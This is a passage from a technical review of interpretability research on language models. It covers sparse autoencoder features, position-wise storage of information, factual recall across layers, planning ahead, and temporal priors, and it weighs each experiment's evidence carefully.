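An autoencoder might find a DNA feature simply because DNA is a distinctive part of the training text. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained model and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys what the model has learned.

The new dictionary still had many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". This is expected, because a shuffled embedding table still gives each token its own fixed vector. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX documents, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them.

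A token feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything. The evidence for the context features is their effect on the model's predictions, which the autoencoder never receives. Removing the feature for Arabic script lowered the probability of Arabic text, and forcing features to stay highly active made the model generate text that matched the features' descriptions.

In larger models, common quality scores for features are often about the same whether the weights are trained or random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the description identified the tokens on which the feature fires. A trivial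 feature can score well because a simple description, such as "fires on the word *file*", identifies those tokens accurately.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how evenly each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in deeper layers, while in random models most features still activated on only one or a few tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared how features relate to one another and also found very little similarity between those of trained and randomised models.

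Features also depend on the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, but only 30% of the features were shared. A feature that has been shown to affect the output does describe something in the model, but another autoencoder may divide the same information differently.

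### Features that fire on a few tokens

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues questioned features that other researchers had linked to reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text. In the 14 main combinations, 30% to 78% of the selected features, depending on the combination, had more than half of their activation on their 30 strongest tokens.

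These percentages cover only the candidate reasoning features in a dictionary, and they vary with the text. At layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 32% with solutions to math problems and 63% with answers to general questions.

Ma and colleagues also inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text. In the main combinations, this made 45% to 90% of the features at least slightly more active. Using another language model, they tested 248 of the remaining features and found text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of these features met the criteria for representing reasoning itself.

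They suggest that sparsity is partly responsible. Suppose reasoning text adds a component of size 1 in a single direction, for a cue such as the word "wait", and another component of size 1 spread over 100 directions, for the many ways to phrase an argument, so that its typical size in each direction is 0.1. If a sparsity penalty subtracts 0.3 from every activation and sets those below 0.3 to zero, the cue's activation falls to 0.7, while less than 0.3% of the squared size of the spread-out component remains. The autoencoder therefore captures the cue but loses most of the spread-out component, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions.

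But a feature can fire on few distinct tokens and still depend on context. The concentration statistic measures which tokens a feature fires on, not how often it fires when those tokens occur. If "the" appears 1,000 times in a dataset, 20 of them in mathematical text, a feature for "the" in mathematics puts all its activation on one token but fires on only 2% of that token's occurrences.

In the study's results for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the general questions, 73 of the 100 features had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens, and 44 showed no meaningful response to inserted tokens. At least 17 features (73 + 44 − 100) must therefore belong to both groups. These features fire mainly on a few tokens, but inserting such tokens into other text is not enough to activate them.

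### Counting characters since the last line break

Some information in a vector has almost nothing to do with which token is there. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The prediction depends on how many characters the current line already has, how long lines are in this text, and whether the next word will fit. The word "called" always has six letters, but it may end 10 or 42 characters into a line.

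For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the vectors after the first few layers. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages, which lie along a twisting curve. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, and about two are active at a time. A label such as "35–55 characters" is accurate, but the model tracks a continuous quantity that no single feature represents.

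A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and separates distant ones. It is a compromise between a straight line and a separate perpendicular direction for each count. A line would be simpler, but 150 points on it would either be too close together to distinguish or require some very long vectors, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length. Separate directions would take up 150 dimensions. Squeezing the curve into six makes it ripple, so that similarity falls below zero as counts move apart and then rises again.

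The curve also lets attention compare the count with the line width. The vector at each newline represents the width of the line it ends. Consider a simplified version in two dimensions, with count $i$ at angle $i\theta$ on a circle and width $w$ at angle $w\theta$. If a head's query and key matrices rotate the counts forward by $\varepsilon\theta$, the attention score between the current token and the last newline is

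$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big((w - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big).$$

The score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\theta = 2°$, $\varepsilon = 5$ and a width of 50, it is 1 at character 45 and 0.64 at character 20. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the score would be proportional to $i \cdot w$ and keep rising with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with different offsets. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but three together can distinguish the two. The model's late layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular sets of directions. This factored code is sufficient for deciding whether the word fits, which depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

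Interventions show that the model uses the count. Deleting the count's six-dimensional subspace in an early layer greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline. In one prompt, replacing the count at the last two tokens with other values changed whether the model started a new line.

### Words placed on a graph

In the line-breaking task, the model applies a skill from training to new text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) tested whether context can give familiar words entirely new relations to each other. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a sequence of words by repeatedly moving to a random neighbour on the grid, and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt did not mention a grid. Any neighbour of the current word is a correct next word.

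At each stage they averaged the vectors of each word over the latest 50 tokens. As the context grew, the two main directions of variation among these averages came to show the layout of the grid. The same happened with rings and hexagonal lattices. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as on the graph. To measure the effect, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy

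$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as neighbours became more similar, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

The new layout does not always replace the old meaning. When the days of the week were placed around a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions still showed the normal week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context, the model followed the scrambled order.

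Researchers dispute whether the layout helps the model choose the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a simpler rule is enough: if B followed A earlier, predict B after A. Disabling the attention heads that carry out this rule made the model much worse at the task.

Even the layout could have a simple cause. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a previous-token head mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. If four words in a ring start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, adding the average of its two neighbours' vectors to each one raises the cosine similarity from 0 to 0.67 between neighbours, but only to 0.33 between opposite words. This mixing does not obviously explain why the layout generally becomes clearer in later stretches of 50 tokens.

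Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that the model infers the graph as well as copying. They mixed walks from two graphs in one context and found both layouts in the vectors at once, in perpendicular subspaces. Patching late layers transferred almost all of the model's preference for one graph over the other.

However, models can make little use of this layout for other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced it in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The models reliably continued a walk placed at the start of their own reply, but struggled to continue the same walk in their reply when it was in the user's message, even though the layout was equally clear in both cases.

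In a second experiment, the models had to infer a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" from examples. Their accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid, while some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The same words' vectors also reflected the grid less closely in the examples than during the walk.

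## Information spread over several positions

A causal transformer can attend to earlier positions at every layer, so it can leave a detail where it occurred and retrieve it when a later token makes it relevant. It can also collect information about a passage at one position, such as the full stop that ends a sentence, and later positions can attend to it there.

### Storage and retrieval

Suppose a story begins "John hates parties." and, after an invitation to a gala, ends "John feels very". The model has to predict whether "excited" or "nervous" comes next. With storage, attention first moves information about John's attitude to the full stop after "parties", and the final position then attends to that full stop. With retrieval, the final position attends directly to "hates".

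If the model stores information before it processes the later text, it may leave out something it will need. Retrieval keeps every detail available, but the final position has to find the right one among the others.

Activation patching from a version with "loves" into the run with "hates" can distinguish the two. The middle layers in this table are those after a summary would have formed but before the final position has used it:

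| Vector replaced | Prediction under storage | Prediction under retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| "hates", first layer | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| "hates", middle layers | No effect | Answer changes |
| Full stop, middle layers | Answer changes | No effect |
| Final position, last layer | Answer changes | Answer changes |

A model that does both should show a partial effect in each of the middle rows.

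### Names, full stops and commas

The best-known evidence that information concentrates at particular positions comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, both now old models. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", converted the vector at the last token of the name into scores for every item in the vocabulary, and examined the top 50. In the upper layers, nearly half of these were words associated with the name, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". The share was much lower at the first token of the name and at the token after the name.

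They then prevented the final position from attending to chosen positions. Without this block, the output of at least one attention step at the final position had the correct answer as its top vocabulary item in 68.2% of prompts. This fell to 37.7% when the final position could not attend to the last token of the name, and to 30.2% when it could not attend to any part of the name. Blocking the last token alone produced 80% of the drop seen when the whole name was blocked.

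However, in the name's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among all vocabulary items, and the attention step moved it to first place. The model apparently stores a broad description at the end of a name and retrieves one attribute from it based on the rest of the prompt.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a similar effect at the end of sentences. They trained linear probes to predict the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from Llama 2's vectors. The predictions were notably better when they added a full stop to each headline and probed the full stop's vector instead of the last word's. They suggest that full stops contain some summary of the sentence. This is evidence that the information can be read from the full stop's vector, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

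Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested use directly, with stories like the one about John. In their version, John hates parties, another character loves them, and the prompt asks how one of the two feels. They fixed the attention weights of Pythia-2.8B, so that the model could not attend elsewhere after the patch, and exchanged only the value vectors:

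| Positions patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including commas | −75% |
| Words before the commas | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two commas mattered as much as all the words before them, so the model used both storage and retrieval. In a version with full stops, the punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text followed each phrase. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may matter more in longer contexts, although 22 tokens is very short by current standards.

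The effect also appeared in real film reviews. For reviews the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half as much.

### Later tests of punctuation

Models differ greatly in how they use punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At one layer at a time, they zeroed either the vectors of all full stops and question marks or those of all other tokens. The punctuation vectors were necessary and sufficient for the answer in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

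Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for summaries than it appears, because the question mark in the example is the last token, where the model has to produce its answer. We would expect its vector in late layers to be sufficient to produce the answer whether the model had stored a summary or retrieved the facts from elsewhere. Swapping the first full stop's vector between two prompts is more informative. In DeepSeek, swapping it at layer 4 made the model answer according to the other prompt about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at neighbouring layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

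In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a second model could rebuild from the vectors at one position. The second model rebuilt the text most easily from vectors at punctuation and words such as "the", and least easily from those at nouns and adjectives. This held for every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined.

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation and common function words from prompts. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without common function words. On a test that scatters facts through 4,000 tokens of text, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 35.9% without punctuation but did not fall when they removed only articles. They interpret the losses as a sign that models store context at these tokens. But deleting function words also removes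 meaning and produces unusual text, which could lower accuracy even if the model stored nothing at their positions.

Uneven concentration of information also matters for methods that average vectors over a span, because an average gives every position the same weight. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) leaves this problem to future work.

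### Factual recall across layers

People often simplify the 2023 work on facts to the claim that a particular MLP layer stores a fact and adds it to the name's vector. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested how much processing the name needs, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The researchers take the vectors of the whole name at one layer and copy them into all later layers, so that those layers can't change them. The name needs no further processing after the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". Counting from zero, this was on average layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

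The next step is to find a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. At each step, the search skips as many layers as possible while the model still answers "German". The vectors of "Angela Merkel" pass directly from one layer on the path to the next, while the skipped layers receive vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.

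| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding as a layer | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a second, different path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Answer lost when only the vectors from the end of the path remain | 44.5% | 56.1% |
| Paths that must also supply information to later positions along the way | 50.1% | 63.8% |

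"Distributed" in the paper's title refers to layers, not to positions in the text. Because the procedure replaces all tokens of a name together, it cannot show how the information is divided among them. The results are therefore compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding that the information is concentrated at the last token. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the paths use every layer up to the one where they end.

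The results weaken the idea that one layer supplies the fact. They also weaken the idea that the finished vectors of a name contain all the information that later positions use. When Hochman and colleagues kept those vectors in the higher layers but replaced the vectors in all the earlier layers with ones for Bill Gates, Llama no longer gave the answer in 44.5% of cases.

Interference could explain some of these failures, because later positions had also received information about Gates. But when the researchers placed the finished vectors in every layer, leaving no trace of Gates, Llama still failed in 37% of cases and Qwen in 63%. This control is imperfect because early layers do not normally process such vectors. The last row of the table gives more direct evidence. In at least half of the paths, later positions depend on information from the name before its processing is complete. In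 about 15% of all paths, they depend on it from the first layer, when the model is unlikely to have retrieved the attribute.

The second paths are longer and end much deeper, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use these paths in normal runs, so the paths show what the layers can do when an experimenter blocks the usual route.

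The roles of attention and MLPs in factual recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs are central in GPT-based models, while attention plays the larger part in Qwen-based ones.

### Information for later tokens

Since later positions can use earlier vectors, training might lead a position to compute something useful only for a later prediction. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why vectors contain information about future tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help predict later tokens, even though they are irrelevant to predicting the next one. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that are best for predicting the next token are also useful later.

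The difference lies in training. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the parameters as used at position $i$. The training signal for the computation at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j > i$ train the model to make the vectors at position $i$ useful for later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier vectors, but training never adjusts those vectors to help later positions.

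They first built a task that requires preparation. The model receives random numbers $x_n$, and the correct output is sometimes

$$y_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

and otherwise just $x_n$. The efficient solution is to compute the sine of each number at its own position, where it is not yet needed, and add the results later. Normal two-layer transformers learned to do this. When the sum was required 30% of the time, their scaled loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

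Ordinary text required much less preparation. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version with no access to earlier positions reached 5.33. Myopic training lost only about 6% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The training texts were all 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not detect preparation over longer distances.

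Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. All positions use the same weights, so a feature that training develops for one position can also appear at others where it has no use. Information that the next prediction does not need may therefore not serve a later prediction either.

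In very small models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap than Wu and colleagues had. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model. Pre-caching seems to matter for coherent stories but not for simple syntax.

They also removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on later and immediate predictions with the ratio

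$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

where $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token $j$ after removing a feature at position $i$. Features with a high $Q$ mainly affect later predictions. Surprisingly, these features contributed less than others to a linear prediction of the next few tokens from a single vector. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The test looked at most five tokens ahead, however, so it says little about plans for the end of a line or paragraph.

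Rhyming couplets are an example of a longer plan. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it continued a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to end the second line with "habit". The later rhyme experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this finding with a different method and model.

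The word "rabbit" does little to help predict the first word of the next line, so the model seems to be preparing for a later word when it represents "rabbit" at the line break. The interventions show that the model uses this plan, but they don't show why training produced it. Rhyme features are directly useful just before the last word of a line, and they could also appear at the line break because the two positions share circuits.

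How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the vectors of small models into short codes and measured how much information the codes contained about future tokens. For sequences from an artificial grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens, but in a path-finding task the codes also contained information about tokens further ahead.

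A vector's role may change from layer to layer. Google DeepMind compared the vectors for full and shortened texts and found that their similarity fell, then rose again in the final layer. The researchers guess that the middle layers hold long-range information for later positions, while the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, which often depends on nearby text.

### Functions shared among attention heads

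Several attention heads may share the work of moving information between two positions. A model can spread one attention function over several heads, just as it can represent a feature across many neurons. Researchers call this attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied it in an 18-layer model with a method called the multi-token transcoder (*Progress on Attention*, preliminary work from Anthropic, 2025).

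The transcoder imitates one layer of the model. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder that turns the vector $x_j$ at each position into feature activations $f_{jk}$. It then moves each feature $k$ between positions and decodes the result at the destination:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h c_{kh}\,A^{h}_{ij}\Big) f_{jk}.$$

Here $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$ of the original model, $d_k$ is the feature's output direction, and $c_{kh}$ is a learned number for how strongly feature $k$ uses head $h$. (An extra "head" that attends only to the current position allows computation that moves no information between positions.) Suppose a feature for negative sentiment has an activation of 2 at "hates", and the final position gives "hates" a weight of 0.3 in one head and 0.1 in another. If the feature uses these heads with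 strengths 1 and 2, its combined weight is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the final position receives an activation of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one attention head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often. Jermyn and colleagues consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

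A second comparison tested whether the content that moves is linked to where it moves. The researchers trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which learns only what vectors contain, and then learned how to move its features through single heads. Except when very few features were active, this did no better than learning content and movement together, and sometimes did substantially worse. Its features were also harder to interpret. The content a model moves is therefore probably linked to where it moves, so a list of the features in one vector may miss the groupings that matter for attention.

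Functions may also extend across layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer. Some of that reduction could come from content that stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, because the joint autoencoder needs to represent it only once.

The transcoder takes its attention weights from the original model, so it cannot explain why the model attends to one position rather than another. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the important step may be choosing which answer to attend to.

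### When a patch or a probe finds nothing

Suppose the final position receives information about John's attitude from both "hates" and the full stop, each with strength 1. If the output depends on the average of the two signals, removing either one lowers it from 1 to 0.5. If it depends on the stronger signal, the output stays at 1 unless both are removed, when it falls to 0. In that second case, patching only the full stop would have no effect, even though the full stop contains the information and would be enough to keep the output at 1 without "hates".

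If a noising patch has no effect, the vector's information about that particular difference is therefore not necessary while everything else is intact, though it may still be present. If a denoising patch has no effect, the vector is not sufficient by itself, but it may still be necessary as part of a group.

Results can depend on which other positions the experimenter changes. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues found that the question mark's vector was enough for a correct answer when every other vector was set to zero. As they restored more of the other tokens but kept the full stops at zero, accuracy fell. They suggest that the additional tokens dilute the information from the question mark.

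A failed probe at the final position is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that this kind of probe could not extract the fact from that vector. The fact may remain at an earlier position that the next layer can attend to. To conclude that the model has lost the fact, a researcher would also have to rule out the earlier positions.

Patching groups of positions avoids part of the problem. If an experimenter replaces the vectors at all positions after one layer, the rest of the run must follow the source text, because the later layers have no other input. The experimenter can then restore the original vectors one position at a time to find a small group that still transfers the behaviour. There may be more than one such group, as with the second paths in factual recall.

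## Whether per-token feature methods assume too much independence

Standard sparse autoencoders encode each position separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this builds a false assumption about language into the method. Their argument, from November 2025, has four steps:

1. Training a sparse autoencoder amounts to finding the most probable feature activations for each vector, given a prior, which is a belief about which activations are likely before seeing the vector.
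2. The sparsity penalty adds up over positions. Under the corresponding prior, activations at different positions are therefore independent and equally sparse on average.
3. Real vectors from the same text are strongly related, and their dimensionality grows with position.
4. The features therefore lose some of the structure in the vectors.

The algebra is sound, and vectors from the same text are clearly related. But the conclusion is weak, because an autoencoder can find related features in related vectors even if its penalty doesn't account for the relation.

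### From the penalty to the prior

Let $f_t$ be the list of feature activations at position $t$. Leaving out the constant offsets, the training loss over a text is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - W_d f_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert f_t \rVert_1 .$$

Bayes' rule says that the probability of the activations given the vectors is proportional to $P(x \mid f)\,P(f)$. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of two terms, which correspond to the two terms of the loss. The reconstruction error stands for $-\log P(x \mid f)$ if errors follow a Gaussian distribution, and the penalty stands for $-\log P(f)$. Undoing the logarithm gives the prior:

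$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \lVert f_t \rVert_1} \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(f_t).$$

Probabilities multiply like this for independent events, such as separate throws of a die. The factor is also the same function at every position. Statisticians call variables with both properties independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

For example, a cooking feature with an activation of 1 on four consecutive tokens adds $4\lambda$ to the penalty. Four unrelated features that each have an activation of 1 on one of those tokens add the same amount, although the first pattern is far more plausible in a recipe.

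Lubana and colleagues derive similar priors for other common autoencoders:

| Autoencoder | Sparsity rule | Number of active features under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalty on the sum of activations | Varies, with the same distribution at every position |
| JumpReLU | Penalty on the number of active features | Varies, with the same distribution at every position |
| TopK | Exactly $K$ active features | $K$ at every position |
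| BatchTopK | An average of $K$ active features over a batch | Varies around $K$, with the same distribution at every position |

Only TopK forces every position to use the same number of features. The other three can use more features for a complicated vector than for a simple one.

### What an independent prior does to related vectors

Consider a single feature, and let $x_t$ now be the vector's component along that feature's direction. The activation that minimises $(x_t - f_t)^2 + \lambda f_t$ is

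$$f_t = \max(0,\; x_t - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty lowers components of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 at three neighbouring positions by 0.1 each, giving activations of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. The pattern across positions stays intact, so a factorised prior does not force the codes to be independent.

A disadvantage of the prior is that it can suppress a feature whose signal is weak. For example, components of 2.0, 0.05 and 2.0 at three consecutive positions give activations of 1.9, 0 and 1.9. A prior that linked neighbouring positions could keep the feature active in the middle, because its activity on either side makes it likely to be present there.

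A sparse autoencoder processes each token's vector separately, but each vector already reflects the tokens before it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) write in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that current methods treat tokens as "stripped of context", which is true of the procedure but not of the input. If 50 consecutive vectors carry information from a recipe, the autoencoder can find the cooking feature in each of them.

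Luo and colleagues tested whether the signals behind standard features last. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the vector's component along the direction of feature $j$ at position $t$. Their measure of persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]}.$$

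A value of 1 means the component is still as high above its average as when the feature was active, and 0 means it has returned to the average. Typical persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and roughly as $\tau^{-0.9}$ in a control that joined sentences from different documents. At these rates, persistence after 100 tokens is about 23% of its value after one token in natural text, but less than 2% in the control. The directions that standard autoencoders learn therefore pick up information that lasts across sentences.

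This measure describes the vectors, where a component can stay high even when the autoencoder leaves the feature off. To measure what the codes miss, Luo and colleagues added the feature activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier to each reconstruction, with one fitted weight per feature. At a distance of one token, this reduced the reconstruction error by 0.6–0.9% in Pythia-160M and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Adding activations from unrelated text did not reduce the error.

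So encoding tokens separately loses some information that real context can restore, but very little by this measure. The test is limited because each earlier feature could contribute mainly along its own direction, and information that matters for the model's output might account for only a small part of the error.

### Dimensionality and the 80% figure

To show that real vectors violate the prior, Lubana and colleagues first measured how dimensionality changes with position in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took vectors at the same position from many texts, scaled them to length 1, and estimated

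$$d_t = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t \cdot x'_t)^2\big]},$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two different texts. If the vectors are equally likely to lie along any of $k$ perpendicular directions, two of them match with probability $1/k$, and the formula gives $d_t = k$. The estimate rose steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed nearly constant, as it must if every position receives the same mixture of vectors.

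Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise to mean that more concepts are needed to explain a vector. But in the example with $k$ directions, each vector needs only one feature, however large $k$ is. The measure counts the directions in use across all texts, so it would also rise if texts began alike and later turned to different subjects. The rise therefore doesn't establish that a vector at position 500 needs more active features than one at position 5. Reconstruction that gets worse as a text goes on would be a more direct sign, and a related paper, also called *Priors in Time*, reports this.

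As a second piece of evidence, Lubana and colleagues projected each vector onto the subspace spanned by up to 500 earlier vectors from the same text, which means they found the combination of earlier vectors closest to the current one. This combination explained up to 80% of the variance.

They plot this share against a baseline, and the gap between the two matters more than the 80% itself. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and 500 vectors generally span 500 of them. A completely random direction would already have, on average,

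$$\frac{500}{2304} \approx 22\%$$

of its squared length in that subspace.

The measured share is far above 22%, but context may not explain the whole difference, because a model's vectors do not spread evenly over all available dimensions. If their variance were spread evenly over only 600 dimensions, 500 vectors from unrelated texts would explain about 500/600, or 83%, of that variance. The most informative baseline therefore uses the same number of vectors from other texts.

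### Similar vectors with different features

Lubana and colleagues also prove that limiting the number of active features can break up the geometry of the vectors by giving some nearby vectors different sets of active features. This must happen if the vectors near some point vary in $m$ independent directions and the autoencoder reconstructs them accurately using at most $K < m$ features at a time.

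With a fixed set of $K$ features, every reconstruction lies in a flat region of $K$ dimensions. An $m$-dimensional patch of vectors cannot fit into this region, so some of its vectors would have a large reconstruction error. The set of active features must therefore change somewhere within the patch.

The toy vectors for "bank" are (2.00, 1.67) in "river bank" and (1.67, 2.00) in "savings bank", with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Suppose an autoencoder can use only one feature per vector and has one feature pointing along each of these two. The codes are then (2.61, 0) and (0, 2.61), with a cosine similarity of 0. Anyone who compared only the codes would conclude that the two uses of "bank" have nothing in common.

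The theorem guarantees a much smaller change than this, because two sets of 20 features count as different even if they share 19. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the active character-counting features change along the curve, but neighbouring counts still share some of them, which shows how overlap can preserve the geometry. The change comes from the limit on active features, so a higher limit would reduce it. The proof doesn't involve time, so the same thing would happen with images or shuffled tokens.

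### Temporal Feature Analysis

The alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part predicted from context and a new part. It uses a single dictionary $D$ for both:

1. An encoder converts the current vector and all earlier ones into activations over the dictionary.
2. An attention step compares the current activations with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones into a predicted code $p_t$.
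3. The method decodes the prediction and subtracts it from the vector, leaving $x_t - D p_t$.
4. An ordinary sparse encoder turns the remainder into a new code $n_t$ with few active features.

Training minimises $\lVert x_t - D(p_t + n_t) \rVert_2^2$, with a sparsity rule for $n_t$ only.

In "river bank", the only vector before "bank" is (2, 0). If we skip the encoding and project the vector for "bank", (2.00, 1.67), onto this earlier vector, the predicted part is (2.00, 0), which "bank" shares with the earlier position, and the new part is (0, 1.67), which "bank" adds.

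"Predicted" is a loose term here, because the query in the attention step comes from the current vector. The method searches the past for material that resembles this vector, rather than forecasting the vector from the past alone.

The method still assumes independence, since its sparsity rule treats the new codes at different positions as i.i.d. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the new codes need not be independent in reality. For instance, an unexpected name in one sentence makes further unexpected details about that person more likely in the next.

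### Reconstruction, stories and garden-path sentences

Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed the vectors of Gemma-2-2B about as well as a BatchTopK autoencoder on stories, web text and code. Both methods had a normalised error between 0.139 and 0.152.

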